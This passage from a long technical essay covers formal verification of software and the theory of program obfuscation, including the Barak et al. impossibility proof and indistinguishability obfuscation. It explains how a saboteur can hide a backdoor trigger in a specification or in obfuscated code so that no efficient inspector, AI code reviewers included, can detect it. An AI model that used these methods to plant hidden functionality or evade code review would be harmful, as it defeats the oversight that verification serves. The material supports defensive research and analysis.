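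A proof checker, which is also a program, verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that the checker is small and itself verified, so getting an invalid proof past it is virtually impossible. It therefore does not matter whether an expert, a language model or the suspected saboteur wrote the proof.

No short proofs of this kind are known for arbitrary circuits, but developers usually have a reason to believe that the program they wrote works, and with enough effort they can turn that reason into a proof.

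Suppose the interlock must answer "release" exactly when both consents are valid. The developer of the clean interlock can prove that it does so for all 2^128 messages by reasoning about the two checks, without testing any messages. The plain interlock violates this specification, so no valid proof exists. The same is true of the locked interlock if its branch has a trigger. If its stored constant is random, the locked interlock almost certainly meets the specification, but the developer would have to prove that no message produces the constant, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. The developer would do better to delete the branch. A customer who insists on a proof can therefore reject the locked interlock without finding its key.

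Proving code correct used to be too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that seL4's proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification states for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines for each line of C.

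A proof about C code does not by itself cover the compiler, so Thompson's argument still applies to the executable. One remedy is to use a C compiler with its own proof of correctness, such as CompCert. Another is to prove properties of the machine instructions directly. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most personal computers. A corrupted compiler cannot undermine this kind of proof, because the proof covers any instructions the compiler added.

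People still have to trust the model, the specification and the checker, and the first two can be long. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the machine code of libsignal, the software library behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody needs to read because the checker has accepted them. But the proof depends on about 26,000 lines that define the processor's instructions and the properties. A person has to read those carefully, and that is about three times as many lines as the C code in seL4. The processor also has to behave as the model describes, which the proposal for old chips tries to make checkable.

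Once a proof covers the machine code, the code need not be readable. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, is written entirely in hard-to-review assembly language, with proofs that the code matches a specification of each algorithm.

### The 123 libraries

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

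The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed generated data into a library and check for failures. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a specification. The proof covers every input under 64 megabytes, not just those tried in a fuzz test. There are roughly 2^512,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a region of memory.

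EconoTimes reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs, not every way of using the libraries. They show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The programs are single-threaded and compiled for RISC-V processors, and the proofs assume a fixed amount of memory and rely on a model of how Linux behaves. Some targets remained unproved, and the proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

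These bounds matter to someone looking for hidden functionality. All three versions of the interlock could satisfy a no-crash specification. The plain interlock outputs "release" when it receives its trigger, exits normally and touches only memory it should. A proof of this would hold for all 2^128 messages but would give no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses the same gap for accidental errors. Logic bugs break the implicit rules for how software should work, but they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. To exclude them, someone has to write those rules down. OpenNET reports that in one part of the project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm conforms to its published standard, which is a specification of this stronger kind. The proof was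 possible because zlib already had a precise standard.

### A proof excludes only what its specification forbids

Even a specification about the right subject can be too weak. Suppose the interlock's specification requires only that it never answer "release" without two valid consents. A program that always answers "hold" satisfies this. For the interlock that might be a nuisance, but a similar omission in the specification for a Safing Command would permit a program that leaves a weapon armed. The specification also must cover every effect that matters. If it covers only the answer, the program could copy the consents to another part of memory and still have a valid proof.

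Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, describe how a theorem can be true but useless. In one example, a language model had to formalise the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true and anything can be proved from it. A proof checker would accept the result because every step is valid.

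Errors like this are common when AI writes the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent produced formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Of these, 89.5% were well formed in the proof language, but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original. Models of real systems have a similar problem. When asked to model the software Etcd, Claude essentially reproduced a textbook description of the algorithm Etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

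These were accidents, but a saboteur could exploit the same gap. A developer who writes both the program and its specification can put the hidden functionality into the specification, and the proof will then confirm that the program matches it. For the interlock, the sentence "answers 'release' exactly when both consents are valid" depends on how "valid" is defined. If that definition also accepts one extra code, the program has a backdoor despite its correct proof. An independent reviewer therefore has to read the specification, including every definition it uses, as suspiciously as the Air Force's reviewers read source code.

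## The 2001 proof that perfect obfuscation is impossible

Even a reviewer who suspiciously reads every line and definition depends on the author to supply something readable. An author with something to hide could obfuscate the finished program. Before 2001, cryptographers had reasons to hope for a general *obfuscator*, a tool that could obfuscate any program.

### What cryptographers hoped for

The idea of program obfuscation dates back to 1976, when Diffie and Hellman wanted a public-key encryption scheme, in which anyone could encrypt a message but only one person could decrypt it. They had no working example. As Barak and colleagues recount, they suggested using a "one-way compiler", which would turn a readable program into incomprehensible machine code. The owner of a secret key could put the key inside an encryption program, compile the program and publish the result.

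An obfuscator would have had other uses. Someone who discovered a fast way to factor large numbers could have sold a program that breaks a particular cipher without revealing the factoring method. A company could have published a program that decrypts two bits, combines them and encrypts the result, so that strangers could compute on data they couldn't read.

The hope rested partly on experience, since programmers know how hard it is to understand badly written code, and partly on theory. The halting problem, Rice's theorem and the hardness of satisfiability all seem to suggest that the only useful thing to do with an arbitrary program is run it. Barak and colleagues considered this speculative and set out to test it, so they needed an exact definition of obfuscation.

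### Virtual black-box obfuscation

An obfuscator O is a procedure, usually randomised, that takes a circuit P and outputs a circuit O(P). It achieves *virtual black-box obfuscation* if it meets three conditions:

- O(P) computes the same function as P.
- O(P) is at most polynomially larger than P.
- For every efficient algorithm A (the adversary) there is an efficient algorithm S (the simulator) such that, for every circuit P, |Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| is negligible in the size of P.

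The adversary reads the obfuscated code and outputs one bit, such as a guess about whether the program has some property. S^P means that the simulator has only black-box access to P, though it also knows P's size. The third condition requires that someone with black-box access could work out whatever an adversary can work out from the code, up to a negligible error.

Restricting the adversary to a single bit of output makes the definition easier to satisfy. If the adversary could output longer strings, it could output the code it received, and no simulator could do the same for a function that is hard to reconstruct from queries. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest reasonable requirement because proving that it can't be met also rules out every stronger one.

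Some programs meet the definition trivially. If a program is known to add a fixed number to its input, one query reveals the number. Anyone can then write an equivalent program, so the code reveals nothing more about the function than the query did. A counterexample therefore has to use a function that queries do not reveal.

### The proof for two programs

Choose two strings α and β of k bits each, at random. Barak and colleagues define two programs:

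- C(x) returns β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.
- D(P) takes the text of a program P and returns 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

C resembles the extra branch of the plain interlock because it reacts to one secret message. D tests whether a program behaves like C on that message.

Anyone who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get 1. This still works after obfuscation, because O(C) maps α to β and O(D) tests for that. If C is replaced with Z, a program that always returns zeros, running O(D) on O(Z) gives 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k. An adversary can therefore distinguish C from Z almost perfectly by running O(D) on the other obfuscated program.

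A simulator with black-box access cannot do this. It gets a non-zero answer from C only if it submits α, and from D only if it submits a program that maps α to β. Since β is random, any particular program does so with probability 2^−k. A reply of zero gives no guidance about what to try next, so after q queries the chance that the simulator has received a non-zero answer is at most about q/2^k. If it has received none, it has seen the same replies it would have seen with Z in place of C.

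The definition would require the simulator to output 1 with probability close to 1 when it has access to C and D, and close to 0 when it has access to Z and D. This is a contradiction, because the two probabilities can differ by only about q/2^k, which is negligible if q grows polynomially with k.

If D accepts programs of any kind, the program it tests might never halt, so D must stop running it after a set number of steps. An obfuscator is allowed to slow C down at most polynomially, so a large enough limit never cuts off O(C).

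### Joining the two programs

The definition applies to obfuscating a single program, so Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program, F, which takes an extra input bit. F behaves like C if the bit is 0 and like D if it is 1. Someone who holds any version of F can fix the bit to 0 or 1 to obtain two programs, F₀ and F₁, and then run F₁ on F₀. Black-box access to F reveals no more than black-box access to C and D separately, so the earlier count of queries still applies.

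This completes the proof for programs that accept inputs of any length, but a circuit accepts only a fixed number of bits. F₀ and F₁ are each the whole obfuscated circuit with one input bit fixed, so they are about the same size, and a circuit's description is longer than its input. If D takes a million bits of input, the description of F₀ is more than a million bits long and does not fit. Widening D's input does not help, because that also enlarges the whole circuit.

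### Evaluating a circuit gate by gate

Barak and colleagues solved this with a new version of D that never needs to take in a whole circuit. It contains a secret encryption key and offers three functions:

1. Given a position i, it returns the i-th bit of α in encrypted form.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns the result in encrypted form.
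3. Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns α if they spell out β. Otherwise it returns zeros.

An attacker who holds a circuit for C first asks for the encrypted bits of α. The attacker then evaluates the circuit gate by gate, using the second function to compute each gate's encrypted output from its encrypted inputs. This produces C(α) in encrypted form without revealing α or β. The attacker submits the result to the third function, which returns α, and then runs the circuit on α to confirm that it is C and not Z. Every query is short, regardless of the circuit's size.

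A simulator can use the same three functions, but it has no circuit for C, so it cannot go through C's gates one by one. It can evaluate its own circuits on the encrypted α, but to get anything from the third function it would have to produce β, and it has no information about β.

It remains to show that the encrypted replies do not reveal α. The scheme encrypts a bit b as the pair (r, f(r) ⊕ b), where r is random, ⊕ flips b if f(r) is 1, and f is a *pseudorandom function*, a keyed function that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Barak and colleagues imagine replacing the replies, one at a time, with encryptions of 0. If any replacement noticeably changed the simulator's output, the simulator could be used to break the encryption. Once all the replies are encryptions of 0, they contain no information about α, so the simulator has only a negligible chance of finding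 it.

The attacker must see the circuit's gates for the attack to work. Barak and colleagues also describe an artificial setting in which circuit obfuscators exist, because every program can call a shared oracle that decodes scrambled circuits and runs them. An obfuscated program in that setting is little more than a random-looking string to pass to the oracle, so the attacker has no gates to evaluate.

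### Why the result needs no unproved assumption

The proof uses pseudorandom functions, which exist if one-way functions do, so it depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. Barak and colleagues removed this assumption for efficient obfuscators by showing that any such obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function.

Suppose a circuit returns a secret bit b on input α and 0 on every other input. Someone with only black-box access to it will almost certainly never find α, and so can do little better than guess b. If the circuit were obfuscated by a virtual black-box obfuscator, someone with the obfuscated code could do no better. But that code completely determines b, because it computes the same function as the original circuit. Therefore, the procedure that takes α, b and the obfuscator's random choices and outputs the obfuscated circuit is easy to run but infeasible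 to invert.

If an efficient obfuscator existed, one-way functions would exist too, and the first theorem would then rule out any obfuscator. So there is no efficient obfuscator for all circuits, whether or not one-way functions exist. Ruling out obfuscators that may take unlimited time still requires the assumption that one-way functions exist.

### Programs that reveal their entire source code

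The full version of the paper proves a stronger result, again assuming one-way functions. Barak and colleagues add a third part to the joined program. Given α as input, this part returns the source code of D and another random string, γ. An attacker with any working version of the program recovers α as before, submits it to the first and third parts, and obtains β, D and γ, which are enough to write out the original source code exactly. Someone with only black-box access cannot efficiently tell γ from a fresh random string.

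The same construction rules out several uses that had made obfuscation attractive. Barak and colleagues describe a digital signature scheme that attaches to each signature the signing key, masked with an unobfuscatable program's γ, and that program's output on the message. People who only see signatures cannot remove the mask, so the scheme is as secure as an ordinary one. But anyone who has a program that produces these signatures can extract the key, even if the program is obfuscated. Similar encryption schemes exist, so no general tool can safely turn private-key encryption into public-key encryption in the way Diffie and Hellman proposed.

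### Approximate obfuscation and shallow circuits

Barak and colleagues extended the theorem to obfuscated programs that make occasional mistakes, where the program is wrong on each input with probability at most ε over the obfuscator's random choices. The attack above could fail against such a program because its queries depend on the gates of C, so the obfuscator could place the mistakes on exactly the inputs the attacker will query. In the modified attack, the attacker re-randomises the encrypted bits before each query. Apart from this fresh randomness, a gate query then depends only on two hidden bits and one of 16 gate types. This makes 64 combinations, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most 64ε. Barak and colleagues left open whether obfuscation is possible if the program may be wrong on a small fraction of all inputs.

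Restricting obfuscation to simple circuits does not help much either. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, some unobfuscatable programs are circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Such gates are a special case of the threshold units that can be used to build neural networks, so even some networks with few layers are unobfuscatable. Any class of circuits too weak to include an unobfuscatable circuit would also be too weak for much of cryptography.

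### When the adversary knows something else

These counterexamples are artificial, so it remained possible that most useful programs could be obfuscated. Goldwasser and Kalai argued in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005) that this was unlikely when the adversary has outside information. In one of their examples, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. Later she gives him another that decrypts only her messages about recruiting. The second program must stay secure even though Bob still has the first, which contains the same key.

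Their definition therefore gives the adversary and the simulator the same *auxiliary input*. This input may depend on the program, as in Alice's case, or be fixed before anyone picks the program from its class.

Their argument applies to functions whose outputs look too random to compress. Suppose a secret function's outputs on some list of inputs appear to any efficient observer to contain more randomness than a small circuit could store. Someone with black-box access can look up all these outputs but cannot produce a small circuit that reproduces them. The obfuscated program is such a circuit. Suppose also that the auxiliary input is a locked message that reveals a secret bit only to someone who supplies a small circuit with the right outputs. Anyone who has the obfuscated program can use it to learn the bit, but the simulator cannot, because it has only black-box access.

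This covers all pseudorandom functions, along with encryption and randomised signature programs that generate their random choices pseudorandomly. But the lock must hide its own secret, and Goldwasser and Kalai could not prove that such locks exist. They concluded that either the locks or all of these cryptographic programs cannot be obfuscated with dependent auxiliary input. They also proved an unconditional impossibility result for a narrower class of programs, which return a cryptographic output only to users who supply the solution to a hard puzzle.

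*The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) shows that the lock exists if indistinguishability obfuscation does. Barak and colleagues had proposed this weaker notion, and their proof does not rule it out. If it exists, none of these cryptographic programs has a virtual black-box obfuscation that withstands auxiliary input, even when that input does not depend on the particular program.

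Auxiliary input also matters when the adversary has no outside information. The original definition requires only that a simulator exist for each adversary, and there might be no practical way to find it. Bitansky and colleagues proved that requiring one universal simulator, which works from the adversary's code, is equivalent to requiring security with auxiliary input.

### Point functions can be obfuscated

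Some simple programs do have virtual black-box obfuscations. A *point function* returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, like a program that checks a password. Goldwasser and Kalai describe constructions by Canetti and by Wee that obfuscate point functions under various complexity assumptions. These constructions meet a slightly weaker definition, in which the simulator's error need not be negligible, but for any polynomial p, some simulator must have an error below 1/p(n). Goldwasser and Kalai proved that any obfuscator for point functions also remains secure when the adversary has auxiliary input that is independent of the password.

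This is consistent with the impossibility proof, even though C is almost a point function. C's code alone need not reveal α. The attacker can learn about α only by also having D, which outputs information about α when given C's code.

The positive result makes hidden functionality harder for an inspector to find, because the condition that guards a branch with exactly one trigger is a point function. The one-way function in the locked interlock might still reveal some bits of the trigger, but efficient analysis of an obfuscated point function reveals essentially nothing about the trigger that queries would not.

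Other researchers extended this to many access-control programs, in an idealised model where everyone can query a truly random function. But in 2014 Bitansky and colleagues wrote that it was still not well understood which programs can be obfuscated in this sense.

### The scaled-down Rice's theorem

Barak and colleagues also used the unobfuscatable programs to refute a restricted version of the scaled-down Rice's theorem. The full conjecture is that code never helps an efficient algorithm to decide a property that depends only on a program's function, and the restricted version covers only a chosen collection of circuits. Anyone with the code of one of these programs can compute the first bit of γ, but nobody can do so efficiently from queries. This does not refute the full conjecture, because the method for computing that bit only has to work on the chosen collection. On other circuits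 its answer might depend on how the code is written, and then it would not be deciding a property of the function.

Proving the conjecture would be even harder, because it would also prove P ≠ NP. With black-box access, determining whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1 takes about 2^n queries. If P equalled NP, an algorithm given the circuit's code could do it efficiently, and the conjecture would be false.

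Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, gave evidence that disproving it is hard as well. Suppose an efficient algorithm could examine a circuit and tell whether it accepts an odd number of inputs. An inspector could then use the algorithm to search for triggers. If a branch condition has any triggers, a standard randomised technique can narrow the condition so that, with reasonable probability, exactly one remains. The narrowed circuit then accepts an odd number of inputs (one), whereas a circuit with no triggers accepts an even number (zero).

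They extended this to any property that changes when a simple function's output flips at any one of exponentially many inputs. An efficient white-box test for such a property would yield circuits far smaller than 2^n that decide satisfiability. They conjectured that looking inside circuits helps, in the sense of the hypothesis, exactly when satisfiability is easy.

*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes the original conjecture as still a major open problem and proves versions of it for much weaker analysts. Suppose the analyst is a circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, and some function f is too hard for such circuits to compute. For any string y, one can write a program that computes f(y) and then, depending on the result, behaves like a program that has the property or like one that lacks it. An analyst that could recognise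 the property could therefore compute f, which no such circuit can do. So these analysts cannot decide any non-trivial property of general circuits. The proof does not apply to real inspectors, because they have far more powerful tools.

### Why the theorem does not help find a trigger

Barak and colleagues proved only that every obfuscator fails on some programs, which they called "somewhat contrived". Other programs may leak nothing when obfuscated, and a program that does leak may reveal something unrelated to any trigger. The proof therefore does not guarantee that an inspector with the full code can find whatever someone has hidden in it.

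In the 2001 proof's construction, the attacker does recover a trigger, since α is the only input to which C reacts. This works only because the program also contains D, which outputs α when given a correct encrypted evaluation of C, and a saboteur has no reason to include D.

The information that an unobfuscatable program leaks may be of little use to an inspector. Suppose a program combines the locked interlock with the unobfuscatable program F, and an extra input bit selects which of the two runs. No obfuscator can turn the combined program into a virtual black box, because every version of it reveals the secrets of F. But F is unrelated to the interlock. An inspector could generate a program like F independently, so receiving one from the saboteur cannot make it any easier to invert the one-way function that protects the trigger.

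Knowing that something exists does not always make it feasible to find. *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems* considers a huge network of people described by a short program that computes whether any two of them know each other. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that the network contains a sizeable group who all know one another or are all strangers. The paper proves that finding such a group can be infeasible even with the program's code, and even if a much smaller group than the theorem guarantees would suffice. The proof assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions shorten their input, but nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

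## Indistinguishability obfuscation and why it can hide a trigger, 2001 to 2014

The impossibility proof did not rule out weaker kinds of obfuscation, and Barak and colleagues proposed two of them in the same paper. The weaker of the two, *indistinguishability obfuscation* (iO), has such a limited guarantee that it at first looked nearly useless. But combined with a pseudorandom generator, it can hide a trigger from every efficient inspector who accepts obfuscated programs.

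### Telling equivalent programs apart

An indistinguishability obfuscator O, like a virtual black-box obfuscator, must preserve a program's function and enlarge the program at most polynomially. The third condition is instead that, for every efficient adversary A and any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function, |Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| is negligible in k. If someone obfuscates one of two such circuits, nobody can feasibly tell which one it was.

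The 2001 counterexample does not violate this condition. Every program that computes the same function as an unobfuscatable program reveals the same secret, so O(C₁) and O(C₂) both reveal it, and it can't be used to tell them apart. The two circuits must be the same size because an obfuscated program may reveal roughly how large the original was. Padding the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing makes the sizes equal.

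An indistinguishability obfuscator exists if running time does not matter. Given a circuit C, it goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It returns the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of the same size, so even an adversary with unlimited computing power cannot tell which one the obfuscator was given. For the interlock program, the search would compare circuits on all 2^128 messages.

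This procedure has no scrambling step, and its output could be quite readable. The definition also guarantees nothing about programs that compute different functions. A clean interlock and one with a working trigger compute different functions, so iO does not obviously help a saboteur.

### As good as any other obfuscator

More encouragingly, Barak and colleagues found that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O hides a program C about as well as any other obfuscator O′ does, provided C is first padded to the size of O′(C). The padded C and O′(C) are equivalent circuits of the same size, so their obfuscations under O are indistinguishable. Anyone who has O′(C) can apply O to it, so O(O′(C)), and therefore the obfuscated padded C, reveals essentially nothing that O′(C) does not. This holds even if O′ is very slow or undiscovered, because nobody has to run it or know how it works.

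Goldwasser and Rothblum formalized this idea in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*. An obfuscator O is *best-possible* if, for every efficient learner L, there is an efficient simulator S such that, for any two equivalent circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size, L(O(C₁)) and S(C₂) are indistinguishable. This means someone can learn nothing from the obfuscated program that they couldn't also learn from any equivalent program of the original's size.

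For efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation is equivalent to iO. If O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, the simulator can obfuscate C₂ itself and run the learner on the result. Conversely, if O is best-possible and the learner outputs the code it receives, then O(C₁) and O(C₂) are both indistinguishable from S(C₂), and therefore from each other. The first half of the argument fails for inefficient obfuscators, because the simulator has to be efficient and could not run them.

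Even the best possible obfuscation may protect a program poorly. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of *ordered binary decision diagrams*, which are flowcharts that read the input bits in a fixed order and branch on each. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and an efficient algorithm can find it from any polynomial-size diagram of the function. Replacing a diagram with the smallest one is a perfect best-possible obfuscation, since the result depends only on the function. But the smallest diagram for a point function, which accepts only one input, plainly shows that input. If a saboteur had to deliver the condition guarding the plain interlock's extra branch in this form, an inspector could always read off the trigger.

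People who write general circuits have more freedom. Under suitable assumptions, point functions have virtual black-box obfuscators, so iO with enough padding must hide the plain interlock's trigger about as well as those obfuscators do.

### Inspectors with unlimited computing power

The slow obfuscator that searches for the first equivalent circuit is secure against adversaries with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that efficient obfuscators almost certainly cannot achieve this security, even for *3-CNF formulas*, which are lists of conditions that must all hold, each an OR of three variables or their negations.

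In the simplest case, suppose a best-possible obfuscator for these formulas were perfect, so that the simulator's outputs had exactly the same distribution as the obfuscator's. To prove that a formula φ has no solution, someone can write down a formula ψ of the same size that obviously has none. The proof is two strings of random choices, one for φ and one for ψ, that make the simulator produce the same output on both formulas. Such strings exist if φ has no solution, because the two formulas are then equivalent. They cannot exist if φ has a solution, because the simulator's output always computes the same function as the formula it receives, and φ and ψ would then compute different functions.

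Anyone could check this proof quickly by running the simulator twice. Perfect obfuscation would therefore give inspectors a short proof for every true claim that a branch never runs, which they lack today.

Under the full theorem, which allows a small statistical difference between the distributions, the *polynomial hierarchy*, an infinite series of complexity classes built on top of NP, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists consider this very unlikely. The same conclusion applies to efficient iO, because it is also best-possible. Its security therefore has to rest on limits to the adversary's computing power.

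To hide a trigger from an inspector with limited computing power, an author needs iO together with some other source of computational hardness. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could efficiently find the first equivalent circuit, so perfect iO would exist, but an inspector could also find every trigger efficiently.

### A trigger that no efficient inspector can detect

A pseudorandom generator supplies that hardness. Let G be a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256, and consider three versions of the interlock program, padded to the same size:

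- The clean program answers "release" only when both consents are valid.
- The dead-branch program also answers "release" when G(x) = c, where x is the message and c is a stored string of 256 random bits.
- The live-branch program is the same, except that its author picked a random message s and stored c = G(s). The message s is a trigger.

The clean and live-branch programs compute different functions, so the definition of iO does not directly apply to them. The dead-branch program connects them because it normally behaves like the clean program but has the same structure as the live-branch program.

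The first comparison is between the clean and dead-branch programs. As with the locked interlock, a random c is an output of G with probability at most 2^−128. If c is not an output of G, the branch never runs, and the two programs compute the same function. They are also the same size, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable.

The dead-branch and live-branch programs differ only in whether c is random or an output of G, and no efficient inspector can tell which, even from readable code. Obfuscation does not make this easier, because an inspector with the readable program could run the efficient obfuscator on it.

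No efficient inspector can therefore tell the obfuscated clean program from the obfuscated live-branch program. Suppose an inspector answered "live" one percentage point more often on the live-branch program than on the clean one. Its rate of "live" answers would then have to differ by at least half a point either between the clean and dead-branch programs or between the dead-branch and live-branch programs. In the first case it would have broken the obfuscator (apart from the 2^−128 chance of an accidental trigger), and in the second case the generator.

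The result assumes that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists and that the author keeps s and the obfuscator's random choices secret. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) derives the existence of such an obfuscator from four hardness assumptions.

Finding the trigger is also infeasible. An inspector who knows which consents are valid can check whether an input is a trigger by running the program on it. The clean program has no triggers, so a method that often found one in the live-branch program could also be used to distinguish the two programs.

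iO conceals more than the locked interlock does. A reader of the interlock program can see the extra branch, but once a program has been obfuscated with iO, the reader cannot tell whether the author wrote one.

Coverage testing exposes the extra branch in readable code, but it also fails once the programs are obfuscated. A coverage tool is an efficient procedure, so any pattern it reports in the obfuscated code must appear about equally often whether or not there is a trigger. The same applies to an AI model that reads the code, provided its running time is within the limits the proof allows.

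Sahai and Waters developed a related method called *punctured programs*, described in Boyle and Pass's *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input*. The method starts with a program containing the key of a pseudorandom function. The program's author replaces that key with a "punctured" one, which works on every input except one, and writes the missing output into the program separately. The program still computes the same function, so iO hides the replacement. Someone with the punctured key cannot distinguish the missing output from a random value, so the author can then substitute a random value without any efficient observer noticing. Here too, the author can change the function undetectably by first switching to an equivalent program.

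### Turning a detector into a search for the trigger

The hidden-trigger argument relies on replacing a live branch with a dead one. In *On Extractability Obfuscation*, Boyle, Chung and Pass proved a result that does not require this replacement. If two circuits differ on at most polynomially many inputs, and an efficient procedure can tell their iO-obfuscated versions apart, then another efficient procedure can use the original circuits to find an input on which they differ.

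The proof works like a binary search. Suppose C₀ and C₁ differ only on one unknown 128-bit input. The searcher builds a third circuit that behaves like C₀ on the first half of the possible inputs and like C₁ on the second half. This circuit is equivalent to C₀ if the unknown input is in the first half, and to C₁ if it is in the second.

The detector can distinguish C₀ from C₁, but it cannot distinguish obfuscations of equivalent circuits. It must therefore distinguish the new circuit from whichever of the two it is not equivalent to. The searcher obfuscates each circuit many times and uses the detector's outputs to determine which half contains the input. After 128 rounds of halving, only one input remains.

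With several differing inputs, the new circuit may not be equivalent to either original, and the detector's advantage can split between the two halves. If the advantage halved at every step, it would soon be too small to measure. Boyle and colleagues noticed that such a split also divides the differing inputs between the halves. If the detector starts with advantage ε and there are d differing inputs, some path through the search keeps an advantage of at least roughly ε/d until it reaches a single input. The searcher follows every path whose advantage is above a suitable threshold and drops the rest.

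This no longer works when d grows faster than any polynomial. The detector's response could then change by a negligible amount at each differing input and still add up to a large difference, so the searcher could not measure the individual changes it needs to follow.

The theorem applies to the locked interlock if only a few messages produce its stored constant. Anyone who could efficiently tell the obfuscated locked interlock from the obfuscated clean one could also efficiently find one of those messages, and so invert the one-way function. iO therefore still hides the branch when a suitable one-way function replaces the generator.

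An inspector with a method that reliably detected such triggers in obfuscated code could therefore also find the triggers, which are evidence that anyone can check. But this also means that detecting a trigger is no easier for the inspector than finding it.

### The evidence against differing-inputs obfuscation

A saboteur might want more than a few triggers. Suppose the interlock accepted longer messages, and a hidden branch ran for any message carrying the saboteur's valid digital signature. There would be an astronomical number of triggers, and only the saboteur could produce them. The theorem of Boyle and colleagues does not cover this case.

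The second notion that Barak and colleagues proposed, *differing-inputs obfuscation*, would cover it. It requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which the programs differ, however many such inputs there are. Boyle and colleagues studied a slightly relaxed version called extractability obfuscation. Later versions also give the adversary auxiliary input.

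Garg, Gentry and colleagues gave strong evidence that no differing-inputs obfuscator can work for all programs and all auxiliary input in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption*. They consider two programs, C₀ and C₁, that contain the public key of a signature scheme. Given a message with a valid signature, C₀ outputs 0 and C₁ outputs 1. On any other input, both output 0. Finding an input on which the programs differ would require forging a signature.

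The auxiliary input is a third program, also obfuscated, that contains the secret signing key. It takes any circuit of limited size, computes a short hash of the circuit's text, signs the hash, runs the circuit on the hash and signature, and outputs the single bit that results. It outputs 0 for an obfuscated copy of C₀ and 1 for an obfuscated copy of C₁, so the user can always tell the two apart without ever seeing a signature. As in the 2001 proof, the attack gives one program the code of another.

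The argument also requires that the third program not leak a valid signature. Garg and colleagues proved that black-box access to the program does not leak one, since each query reveals only one bit about a signature on a fresh message. They conjectured that its obfuscated code does not leak one either. If the conjecture is true, general differing-inputs obfuscation with auxiliary input does not exist.

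They could not say objectively which, but they pointed out that the conjecture is easier to test, because anyone who broke it could prove it by producing a valid signature. They knew of no such attack on the obfuscators proposed at the time.

Boyle and Pass extended this evidence to the case without auxiliary input. They showed how to move auxiliary input of bounded length into the programs themselves, which turns a counterexample that uses it into one that does not. The argument requires a version of the conjecture for Turing machines, which accept inputs of any length.

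Boyle and Pass also examined a more cautious notion, *public-coin* differing-inputs obfuscation, in which the adversary sees all the random choices used to make the two programs. This excludes the signature counterexample, since those choices reveal the signing key. But they found that if suitable collision-resistant hash functions exist, public-coin obfuscation for Turing machines and *extractable one-way functions* cannot both be possible for every auxiliary input. With an extractable one-way function, anyone who can produce an output must also be able to produce a matching input.

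Earlier work had argued only that differing-inputs obfuscation was implausible. In *New Negative Results on Differing-Inputs Obfuscation*, Bellare, Stepanovs and Waters (2016) proved that it is impossible for Turing machines if it must withstand adversaries with more than polynomial running time, assuming there are one-way functions that are similarly hard to break.

These results give an inspector little practical help. To use Garg and colleagues' attack against a signature-controlled branch, the inspector would need a program containing the saboteur's signing key, which the saboteur has no reason to supply. Garg and colleagues still considered it reasonable to assume differing-inputs security in many specific cases. The results do not affect the hidden-trigger argument for the interlock, because that argument needs only iO and a pseudorandom generator.

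### When the equivalence has a short proof

The definition of iO covers every pair of equivalent programs, including pairs whose equivalence nobody can feasibly verify. This makes security claims hard to test. If someone presents a method for distinguishing two obfuscated programs, a referee must first confirm that the originals are equivalent, which may take exponential time.

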